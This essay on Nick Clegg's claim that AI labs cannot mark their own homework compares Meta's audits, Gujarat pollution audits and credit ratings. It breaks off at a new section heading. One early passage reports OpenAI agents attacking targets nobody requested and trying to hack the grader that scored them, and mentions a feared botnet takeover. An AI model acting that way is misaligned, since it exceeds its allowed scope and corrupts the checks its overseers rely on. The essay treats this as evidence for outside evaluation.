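# Nick Clegg's claim that AI labs cannot mark their own homework

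## What Clegg said in Amsterdam and what it means

Nick Clegg was deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom from 2010 to 2015. He worked for Meta, the company that owns Facebook, from 2018 to 2025 and became its president of global affairs. On 24 September 2026 he told an audience in Amsterdam that AI companies will not be able to go on judging the safety of their own products. The idea that they can "carry on marking your own homework for the next 10, 20 years", he said, "ain't going to happen". Marking homework is British usage for grading it, and people have long made the same complaint about businesses that inspect themselves. The complaint applies most strongly to the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

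Clegg spoke at HumanX, an AI industry conference, in a twenty-minute session with Hadas Gold, CNN's AI correspondent. HumanX's page *Nick Clegg* lists the session as "Europe, Sovereignty, and the AI Race". Homework came up because Gold asked about reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pushed back on a proposed standards body similar to FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices securities brokers in the United States. According to *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026), Clegg replied that he had left Meta at the beginning of 2025, did not speak for it and had not followed Zuckerberg's comments. He instead gave his own view that leaving labs to do their own thing voluntarily is "not going to work".

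Clegg's reason was public anger, which he described as an "almost pitchfork rebellion" against AI, most visible in the many data centre projects that developers have cancelled in the United States. He said it will get worse without baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability that apply to everybody, though this is Constantin's paraphrase and the wording may not be exact. He also spoke of a "power paradox": generative AI gives each user new abilities, but it costs so much to build that it concentrates power in very few hands.

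Clegg spoke after a bad summer for the labs. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI system had hacked into another AI company. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), and more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government for regulation.

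Then, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI now does so much of the work of building its successors that progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the result. The second was the July incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Hacking the grader would have let the agents mark their own homework. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

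The essay proposed three steps: embedding outside evaluators in each lab, setting common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to embedding evaluators. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reported that they would get desks, access badges and company laptops. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*.

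By the time Clegg spoke, the heads of two leading labs had already conceded a good part of his point. Clegg and Amodei seem to differ on voluntary action. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that, because laws take time, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards". Clegg thinks voluntary schemes will fail. Their positions are closer than this suggests, though, because Amodei also wanted governments to make the other labs accept embedded evaluators, and the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation that would cover testing and auditing.

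### How a lab marks its own homework

Self-assessment means that a lab judges for itself how dangerous its models are and whether its precautions suffice. It starts with a safety framework, a published policy that sets out capability thresholds and the precautions each one triggers. A threshold might be the ability to give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires additional safeguards as models reach specified levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

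When a new model is nearly ready, the lab's staff test whether it has crossed any of these thresholds. They write up the tests and results in a system card, which the lab publishes with the model. The lab's leadership decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards. A lab may also publish a risk report from time to time, making a case that the combined risks from all its models are acceptable.

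The same company picks the threshold, designs the test, decides how hard to push the model and interprets ambiguous scores. The verdict can be too favourable even if nobody lies. A team that expects a model to be safe may well stop testing once it gets that result, particularly with a release date approaching. Amodei himself writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom".

A serious argument for self-assessment is that a lab knows its own model better than anyone else and has the staff and computing power to run tests that an outsider could not. An outsider who sees less may judge worse. Any replacement for self-assessment therefore has to produce better judgements, which independence alone does not guarantee.

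Outside checks come in two main kinds. In a third-party evaluation, people who do not work for the lab test a model or review the lab's evidence, and report what they find. An audit is narrower and more formal. The auditor checks a company's claims or controls against a stated standard and signs an opinion. The difference matters for AI because the only standard available may be the lab's own safety framework. In that case, a clean audit shows that the lab followed the framework but does not show whether the framework is adequate.

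### Three things the phrase could mean

"You can't go on marking your own homework" is a good line partly because it is vague. It could express any of these claims:

- **Prediction:** the public, and the governments that answer to it, will not put up with self-assessment for much longer.
- **Reliability:** labs' assessments of themselves are biased, so they will sometimes call a dangerous model safe.
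- **Legitimacy:** even an accurate self-assessment should not be the last word, because a private company has no right to settle the matter for everyone else.

Someone can easily hold one of these claims without the others. If every lab's self-assessments were perfectly accurate, the reliability claim would be false but the legitimacy claim would be unaffected. If governments appointed a distinguished examiner who had no access to the models, that might calm the public, and so fulfil the prediction, without making anyone's assessment more reliable.

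Clegg's words support the prediction most plainly. "Ain't going to happen" and "not going to work" are forecasts, and the evidence he offered for them is the backlash. The backlash is real. The Week's *The march of the data centres* cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans did not want a data centre in their area, which makes data centres less welcome than nuclear power stations. But the reasons people give have little to do with who tests the models. They object to the noise, the diesel generators, the water and electricity that data centres consume, the higher utility bills and the small number of jobs at a finished site. Testing a model for its skill at cyberattacks does nothing about any of these. The Week also mentions a deep distrust of corporate power, which outside checks might help with. Still, the cancelled projects are better evidence that the public could force some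 change on the industry than that the change would be standards for transparency and testing, since a ban on new data centres would address more of the complaints.

Clegg's forecast also allows a lot of time. A lab could mark its own homework for another nine years without proving him wrong. Amodei's worry about the botnet is on a timescale of six to twelve months. If that is even roughly correct, the prospect of self-assessment ending sometime before 2046 is not much comfort.

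Clegg said very little in Amsterdam about how reliable the labs' self-assessments are. The homework idiom implies that they mark themselves too generously, but he gave no example of a lab that got its own assessment wrong. He comes closest in an interview with Thought Economics, where he says that big tech companies "have their own agendas and interests", then adds that most of the people he worked with in Silicon Valley grappled seriously with hard questions. That fits the view that a company can be biased while its staff are honest, but doesn't establish it. Establishing it would require cases in which outsiders examined the same evidence as the company and reached a different verdict.

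The legitimacy claim has more support than it first appears. If the trouble with AI is that it gives power to a few people, accurate reports from those people do not fix it. Clegg has made similar points elsewhere. Thought Economics' *How to Save the Internet* quotes him as saying that platforms "exist to serve society" and "society doesn't exist to serve them". In April 2026 he told the New Statesman, for *Nick Clegg is not sorry about the AI revolution*, that his years in Silicon Valley had left him "somewhat radicalised" about Europe's dependence on American technology, which he thought incompatible with "basic sovereignty". These complaints are about who makes the decisions, and they would hold even if the decisions were always correct. In Amsterdam, however, he does not seem to have explicitly connected concentrated power to the need for standards. Constantin reports the power paradox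 alongside the call for standards, but does not present it as the argument for them. The fairest reading is probably that Clegg made a prediction informed by a belief about legitimacy.

### What Clegg has at stake, and what he used to say

Clegg now earns his living from AI. He is a general partner at Hiro Capital, which invests in European companies working on spatial computing, technology that lets computers work with three-dimensional space. He sits on the advisory board of Efekta, whose AI teaching platform serves more than 4.5 million students. He is also a director of Nscale, a British company that builds and runs data centres for AI. The day before the talk, Ingham (2026) reported in *Nick Clegg's Nscale shares worth $18m as data centre firm plans float* that he held 917,460 shares in Nscale, worth about $18 million at the valuation of roughly $35 billion that the company was seeking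 on the stock market. One of Nscale's largest customers is Anthropic, a frontier lab that has agreed to buy $45 billion of computing capacity from it over six years, according to The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn IPO*.

Clegg is a director of a data centre company, so his example of cancelled data centres is not neutral. He stands to gain if the rebellion dies down, and he thinks baseline standards would help. This does not make him wrong, since someone who sells data centres has every reason to find out why people hate them. But his stake suggests some care with the remedy, because the standards needed to soothe the public may be quite different from those needed to catch a dangerous model, and his financial interest lies mainly in soothing the public.

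Clegg has not come to see AI as especially dangerous, either. In July 2023, when Meta released its Llama 2 model free to the public, he told the BBC that the hype had "run ahead of the technology" (Fortune, 2023). He said warnings of existential threats mostly concerned models that did not exist yet. The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* (2023) quotes him as saying that the models Meta was giving away were "in many ways" quite stupid. That November, he was still making the case by analogy in remarks Fortune (2023) published. Ten years earlier, he said, people had predicted that self-driving vehicles would leave no truck drivers, and now America was short of them.

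Clegg's opinion of the warnings has not changed since then, although the models have changed enormously. On 29 October 2026, five weeks after Amsterdam, Lester (2026) reported in *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg* that he had called the idea of AI turning into a Terminator-type robot "just nonsense".

Clegg's view of who should assess AI models has changed. In that same July 2023 interview, he offered as reassurance that Meta had 350 people "stress-testing" its models, so he evidently expected listeners to find self-assessment convincing. He has also used the homework phrase before, in Meta's defence. At Chatham House, he said the company's published figures on harmful content were "not just marking our own homework", because the accounting firm EY audited them.

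Clegg's position therefore does not depend on believing in catastrophe. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is silly can agree with everything he said in Amsterdam, which helps if the aim is to build a majority for outside checks. People who do fear catastrophe will need more than he is offering, because they want dangerous models caught, and reassuring the public does not help with that if the reassurance is mistaken.

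### Four questions for any outside check

Clegg did not say who should examine the labs' models, and he said the standards he wants need not mean testing before release. Unless an outside body tests a model before the public can use it, the lab alone decides whether to release it, and outsiders examine it only afterwards. That may be tolerable for a chatbot that gives poor advice, since the company can withdraw or correct it. It is much less so for a model like Llama 2, which Meta could not have recalled once people had downloaded it. Clegg may not have intended this, but a regime of transparency, testing and accountability could be fully in force while labs still made the most important judgement, whether to release a model, on their own.

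The word "standards" covers a wide range of arrangements, then, from nearly toothless to very intrusive. Four questions sort them, and they work as well for a factory inspection or a credit rating as for an AI lab:

1. Who sets the standard?
2. Who does the checking, and with what access?
3. Who chooses and pays the checker?
4. Who may publish the result, and who may act on it?

Amodei's embedded evaluators would do well on some of these and poorly on others. Their access would be strong, because they would work inside the company with roughly the permissions of its internal risk teams and could examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. The standard is weaker, at least at first, because they would largely verify that the lab follows the practices it claims to follow, which it wrote itself. The lab also initially chooses the evaluator, since Anthropic made the commitment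 unilaterally and no law obliges it to accept one body over another.

Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports that the contract would let evaluators publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, though the company could redact parts that are sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons. How much this limits what evaluators can publish depends on how the company uses it, because "commercially sensitive" could describe almost anything about how a frontier lab trains a model. The evaluators may also report incidents and help assess whether a model is safe, but the plan for this first step gives them no power to stop a release.

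## Facebook's outside checks while Clegg ran its policy

Clegg made his homework remark in September 2024, a few months before he left Meta, at Chatham House, a foreign affairs institute in London. He was there to discuss whether democracy could survive the pace of technology. The institute's director, Bronwen Maddox, asked how Meta was handling a year in which some four billion people could vote. Clegg cited 40,000 people working on elections and safety, about 100 independent fact-checkers, an Oversight Board, and figures on harmful content that Meta published every twelve weeks and that he thought EY was auditing. Later, according to Chatham House's transcript, he said that hate speech had fallen by more than half in two or three years, to about 0.02% of what people see on Facebook, and called this "an audited statistic".

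In *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*, Sarang (2020) announced on Facebook's behalf that the company would look for an outside auditor, since "no company should grade its own homework". Facebook had therefore accepted, at least on paper, the principle that Clegg later put to the AI labs in Amsterdam. It was also fairly free to decide how to apply that principle, so the EY audit and the Oversight Board are a good test of what happens when a company arranges its own outside checks.

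### What EY audited

Facebook began publishing its Community Standards Enforcement Report in May 2018. By the end of 2021 the report covered 14 kinds of banned content on Facebook, from spam to terrorist propaganda, and 12 on Instagram. Most of its measures describe Meta's own activity: how many items it acted on, what share it found before a user complained, how many decisions people appealed and how many items it restored. The exception is prevalence, the figure Clegg quoted, which estimates how much banned content people still see.

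Prevalence is Meta's estimate of the share of all views that showed content violating its rules, so a prevalence of 0.02% means two views in every 10,000. To calculate it, Meta takes a sample of views and has at least two reviewers judge whether each sampled post breaks its rules. A third reviewer settles disagreements.

Meta chose these measures and wrote the rules behind them, but it had asked outside experts in statistics, law and other fields whether it was measuring the right things. Sarang reports that they broadly agreed that it was, but recommended additions such as figures on appeals.

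The audit took 21 months from promise to publication. Meta invited bids in August 2020, picked EY the following May and published the result in May 2022. Sarang writes in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that EY had full access to the data it needed and to dozens of employees, and recalculated figures for itself. In its opinion, dated 6 May 2022 and included in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), EY concluded that Meta had suitable controls over the data and that its figures for the last quarter of 2021 were "fairly stated, in all material respects", accountants' wording for a clean opinion.

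This was a real check because data can easily go missing between the system that deletes a post and the system that counts deletions, and EY examined the safeguards against that. According to Meta's *CSER 02 Assessment Scope* (2022), one safeguard was to compute every metric at least twice by separate routes and investigate any difference above 0.1%.

But EY expressly gave no assurance about Meta's policies, or about how Meta identified and labelled the content that violated them. This matters because prevalence depends on those labels. If reviewers wrongly pass half the hate speech in a sample, the published figure will be about half what it should be, even if the calculation is correct. If Meta narrows its definition of hate speech, prevalence falls even if users post the same things as before. Meta published no prevalence figure that quarter for child sexual exploitation or for child nudity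 and physical abuse, so EY had none to check.

A figure can also be right in every respect and still miss the harm people care about. Suppose 100 teenagers use an app, and the company redesigns it so that they scroll for twice as long:

| | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Posts each teenager sees in a week | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total views | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Views of posts that break the rules | 20 | 30 |
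| Prevalence | 0.02% | 0.015% |

Prevalence has fallen by a quarter, and an auditor who redid the calculation would get the same answer. But the teenagers see 50% more rule-breaking posts and spend twice as much of their week watching videos. The extra hours of harmless videos lower prevalence because they increase the total the company divides by. Prevalence also doesn't show who saw the rule-breaking posts, so one child could account for all 30 views.

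Meta had asked EY to check only whether the company was counting correctly, not whether it was counting the right things or whether its products were safe. That was the audit's scope, so none of this is a criticism of EY's work.

EY's opinion also covered only one quarter, the last of 2021. The transcript in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q4 2021* (2022) shows that Clegg opened the press call presenting that quarter's figures, about two months before EY signed. The prevalence of hate speech on Facebook that quarter was between 0.02% and 0.03%. An opinion on one quarter cannot establish a fall over two or three years, and EY warned that controls may become inadequate as conditions change. Unless EY had repeated the work, an auditor had last examined the process behind the "audited statistic" of 2024 more than two years earlier.

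Meta has since filled part of the gap. In 2022 it promised to publish figures on the accuracy of its enforcement decisions, and in 2025 it began publishing them. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which implies that roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. The figures are useful, but here too Meta is reporting on its own judgement.

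### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board looks much more like an independent authority. It began work in 2020 and hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Its members include academics, media veterans and civil society figures. Meta funds it through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to cut off the money after a ruling it dislikes. Facebook chose the first co-chairs and then selected the other founding members with them.

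The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta. According to an annex published by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, the Board overturned Facebook in four of its first five decisions, in January 2021. That record is evidence against the view that the Board simply does what Meta wants.

A ruling about one post affects very little on a platform with billions of users. Most of the Board's potential influence lies in its recommendations about Meta's general rules, but these do not bind the company, as Dawn reported in December 2025. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Board had made 317 recommendations since 2021, and 74% of them were implemented, in progress or described by Meta as work it already did. That count is generous, because a recommendation to do what Meta already does changes nothing, and one in progress may stay that way for years.

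Meta's published list for the second half of 2025 separates the categories. Of the 89 recommendations, Meta had completed 21, or fewer than a quarter. It had 49 in progress, classed 17 as long-term and planned no further updates on the other two. The list probably leaves out recommendations that Meta closed in earlier years, so this is not its overall compliance rate, but it does suggest that a headline figure like 74% can include a lot of unfinished work.

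The Board's remit has also been narrow. It did not take up its first review of how Meta disables whole accounts until the second half of 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). The Board also depends on Meta for much of its information. In 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a system that gave posts by celebrities and politicians extra review before they were removed. The public had learned the scale of cross-check from a leak.

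Clegg may have regarded the Board as a stopgap. Ofcom's annex quotes him as hoping that it would be "co-opted in some shape or form by governments". A public authority would then have backed the check, which is closer to what he now seems to want for AI.

### What came out by other routes

The leak came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to US regulators and The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories from them in September 2021. In the best-known finding, from Instagram's own researchers, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

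According to The Media Leader, Clegg responded that the leaks "contained deliberate mischaracterisations" of what the company was trying to do. There are good reasons to be careful with the 32%, since it describes girls at moments when they already felt bad, and people are sometimes wrong about what causes their moods. Still, it was evidence about a harm that worries parents, who got it because an employee broke the company's rules.

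Haugen testified to the US Senate on 5 October 2021, in the first week of the quarter that EY later audited. Her documents and EY's clean opinion do not conflict, because EY checked a count of posts that broke the rules, while Instagram's researchers had asked how the product made people feel.

The difference is sharper in another internal survey from 2021, in which 19% of young teenagers on Instagram reported unwanted nude images, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). The figure became public in 2026 through a lawsuit. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a deposition that the company does not share survey results "in general" and that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". Meta similarly told Business Insider that other surveys the states had cited do not measure prevalence in the way the complaint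 suggested.

Meta is right that they do not, but the survey and the audited figure could easily both be accurate, because a tiny rate per view can add up to a substantial chance of exposure for a child who sees many posts. In the last quarter of 2021, adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.02% to 0.03% of views on Instagram. If such posts reach everyone equally, then at the middle of that range, a teenager who looks at 200 posts a day, or 1,400 a week, has a 1 − (1 − 0.00025)^1,400 chance of seeing at least one in a week, or about 30%. Meta published the rate per view but not the survey.

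Meta's strongest defence is that its rivals did less. Clegg told Chatham House that Meta was "the only company" to have set up anything like the Oversight Board, and that it had spent about $20 billion in recent years on safety and related work. He had also helped set up a programme in which academics from about 11 US universities ran experiments on Facebook with very large groups of volunteers during the 2020 election. He said that Meta only built the systems for the experiments, and that the academics found that changing how Facebook ranked and spread posts made almost no difference to political behaviour.

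This is a strong argument. Haugen could leak the research only because Facebook had done it, and if such research leads to scandal, other companies will learn not to ask teenagers how their apps make them feel. But doing more than competitors is a low bar when competitors do little, and it does not answer the complaint about the surveys. Meta let outsiders examine a good deal, but it decided which results they would see.

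The states sued Meta, which gave them a check that the company did not control. They accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to drive compulsive use by children and of misleading families about the risks. The trial opened in California on 18 August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, testified that internal studies showed far more harm to young users than Meta publicly acknowledged, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). Meta agreed to settle eight days into the trial. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, at up to $17.1 billion. A separate deal with Texas brings the total to roughly $18 billion.

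Meta denied all wrongdoing, Scientific American notes, and its settlement does not prove that the apps addict children, because companies sometimes pay to end cases they think they should win. But neither EY nor the Oversight Board could have determined whether the apps are addictive. Compulsive scrolling breaks none of the Community Standards, so it affects prevalence only by adding views to the denominator. The Board hears appeals about content decisions, so a child cannot appeal to it about a feed that keeps them up at night.

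The settlement, which needs a court's approval, covers the design of the product itself. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a default block from midnight to 6am, both of which only a parent can lift. The defaults matter, since Clegg had said at the Chatham House event that parents were not using the roughly 50 child safety tools Meta had built, according to press coverage quoted in *If You Build It, They Won’t Come* (2024). If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour. That condition presumably reflects a fear that teenagers would otherwise move to a rival app, and it is a decent argument for Clegg's view that standards should apply to everybody.

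Meta must also bring in an independent auditor for five years, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). This auditor will have a much stronger position than EY had. The standard comes from a court judgment that Meta negotiated with the states and cannot rewrite alone. The auditor will report to a committee of attorneys general, with summaries for the public, and may take concerns to the attorneys general, who can go back to court. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the auditor will also assess how effective the safety features are, which nobody had asked EY to do.

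## What factory audits and bond ratings show about who pays the examiner

Meta picked EY itself, and there is no evidence that EY went easy on it. One audit cannot show whether that choice mattered, because nobody knows what an auditor picked by someone else would have concluded. Clegg's claim rests on the assumption that an examiner's interests affect the mark. Testing that assumption requires a group of similar companies, only some of which choose their own examiner, and an independent way to find out the right answer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had both in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, for their 2013 paper *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

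### Factory audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. If the report showed a violation, the regulator could fine or close the plant.

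The audit system had strict rules but worked badly in practice, and everyone involved knew it. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid around 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants both said a report could cost as little as 10,000, or about $200. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements. The regulator barely reviewed the reports because it did not believe them. Industry sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up, and lost.

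The researchers and the regulator tried out a different system in 2009 and 2010. The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to submit audits. For 233 of them, picked at random, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The plant paid nothing.
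- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat but not when it would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

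The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. The pollution limits and the regulator's powers were the same for both groups.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at some plants under the old system, which those plants' auditors were not expecting. The starkest results were for suspended particulate matter, the fine solids and droplets in chimney gas, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of the plants were within the limit, but the colleges found that 59% were over it.

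The auditors' figures were also bunched just under the limit. The table gives the share of particulate readings that fell between 75% and 100% of it:

| | Auditor's reading | College's repeat reading |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

The colleges did not find the same bunching just inside the limit, as they would have if plants had been aiming for it to save money on filters. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues think auditors found it cheaper to write down a narrow pass than to measure properly, even when the plant would have passed easily.

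Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

The same audit firms, with the same qualifications, reported different results depending on who had hired them and who might check their work. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit at assigned plants than at plants that had hired it. The difference therefore can't be explained simply by the new system attracting more honest auditors. This is about as close as anyone has come to a direct test of Clegg's claim, and the result supports it.

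Plants under the new system also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Its size is somewhat uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate.

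Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly moved. This fits how the regulator behaved. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than one and a half times over. Accurate reports apparently led plants to clean up only where a bad report would bring a penalty. This bears on who may act on an evaluation of an AI lab, because an independent evaluator with no enforcement behind it might produce honest reports about models that are just as dangerous as before.

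### Which part of the reform did the work

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Testing each change separately would have required splitting the 473 plants into groups too small for reliable results.

The parts also depend on each other, which is a reason not to expect a neat division. If auditors get a higher fee but nobody repeats their measurements, they can pocket the money or pass some of it back to the plant. If someone repeats the measurements but the plant still picks the auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings auditors work. And if an outsider assigns the auditor but the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, the auditor will still skip it.

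Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when the accuracy bonus began, while it stayed flat at the other plants. This suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. It is weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers did not randomise who got the bonus and something else could have changed that January.

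Better evidence on the choice of auditor comes from Italy, where mayors used to choose the professionals who reviewed their towns' budgets. In 2011, during the debt crisis, the national government began assigning auditors at random, starting in each town when the sitting auditor's three-year term ended. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that switched early with towns that switched later. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited, 57% were serving a second term, and 7% had the same surname as a local politician. Afterwards, each figure was about 1% or lower. Towns with a randomly assigned auditor increased their net budget surplus by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly by collecting more property tax.

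Healthier budgets don't necessarily mean more accurate audits. Italian auditors also advise the towns they check, so some of the gain may have come from better advice. The reform also brought many new people into the job, but Vannutelli still found sizeable effects in larger towns, which could draw only from experienced auditors. The effects were also stronger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could still hope to be reappointed. Taking the choice of auditor away from the examined party seems to help even without Gujarat's repeat measurements and bonuses.

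### When S&P began charging issuers

A factory auditor mostly measures, while a credit rating agency has to judge whether something will go wrong, which is closer to what an AI evaluator does. The agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay, and a better grade lets the borrower pay less interest.

Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the issuers, the companies whose bonds it graded. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used the gap between the two dates by comparing the grades both agencies gave to the same corporate bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978. If S&P's grades had risen because companies were becoming safer, Moody's grades should have risen too, leaving the difference between them unchanged.

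When only Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A summary by Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) puts the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. That lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

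This fits the conflict of interest well, but unlike the Gujarat study, it has no second measurement to check the ratings against. S&P's ratings moved towards Moody's, which alone does not establish which agency had been right before. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switches and reached a much more favourable conclusion about issuer-pay. After an agency began charging issuers, its ratings became relatively better and earlier predictors of default, and its more optimistic ratings tended to go to companies that later made more profit. Bonsall's explanation is that companies give an agency they have a contract with information that they do not give the public, which would mean some of the higher ratings were better informed.

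Both accounts could be partly true, since an agency can learn more from its clients and also rate the most valuable ones too generously. Bonsall's point matters for AI because a lab may show very little to an evaluator it dislikes. But it is an argument for access, which a lab can give without choosing or paying the evaluator. The auditors in Gujarat entered the plants and took samples even though the plants did not pay them.

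Ratings do not always improve when someone other than the issuer pays. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which charges investors, with three agencies that charge issuers. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters favour the interests of the investors who pay them, although scrutiny from a company's more sophisticated investors reduces the bias. An AI evaluator funded by a lab's competitors would have a similar conflict of interest, with an incentive to judge the lab too harshly.

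### Does reputation keep paid examiners honest?

Defenders of the present arrangements have a good reply, which is that an examiner's business depends on its credibility. If a rating agency gave every client top marks, investors would stop believing it and clients would have no reason to pay. A sensible agency should therefore refuse to inflate one client's rating in order to protect its business with the rest. The argument is strongest where a few large firms have a lot to lose, as in bond rating, where three agencies rate at least 95% of corporate bonds, according to Penn State.

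S&P left most of its ratings alone, possibly because it feared for its reputation, but raised ratings for clients whose business was worth more. Concern for its reputation may therefore have limited the damage without preventing it.

*What Does Reputation Buy?*, a companion paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), provides direct evidence from Gujarat. It measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had hired themselves. Fifteen of them reported less pollution on average than the colleges found, though the gap was statistically significant for only seven. A few firms reported accurate results and stayed in business, even though most customers wanted inaccurate ones. Fairly accurate firms even seemed to earn about 12% more in audit fees than fairly inaccurate ones, but with so few firms the difference could be due to chance.

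The likely explanation is that some cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to prove to the regulator that they were clean. The head of the pollution board said that the board knew which auditors were good and which were bad. Auditors' reputations helped clean plants find honest auditors, and presumably helped dirty plants, which had the strongest reason to avoid an honest audit, find lenient ones. When the client chooses the auditor, an auditor can make money from a reputation for leniency as well as from one for accuracy.

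Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation should work better in a market with few sellers than among dozens of small audit firms, but they doubt that it is enough and point to recent American history. S&P and Moody's, two of the most valuable brands in finance, settled with the US government over the inflated ratings they gave mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis, as *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts.

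Reputation also depends on mistakes coming to light. When a top-rated bond defaults, it embarrasses the agency that rated it. An evaluator that wrongly passes a dangerous AI model may look competent for years, because nobody has yet misused the model or because the harm is hard to trace. If the first visible mistake is a catastrophe, the damage to the evaluator's reputation comes too late to prevent it. There are also very few frontier labs, so an evaluator that loses one client may lose a large part of its income, which makes it more costly to be strict.

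### What carries over to AI labs

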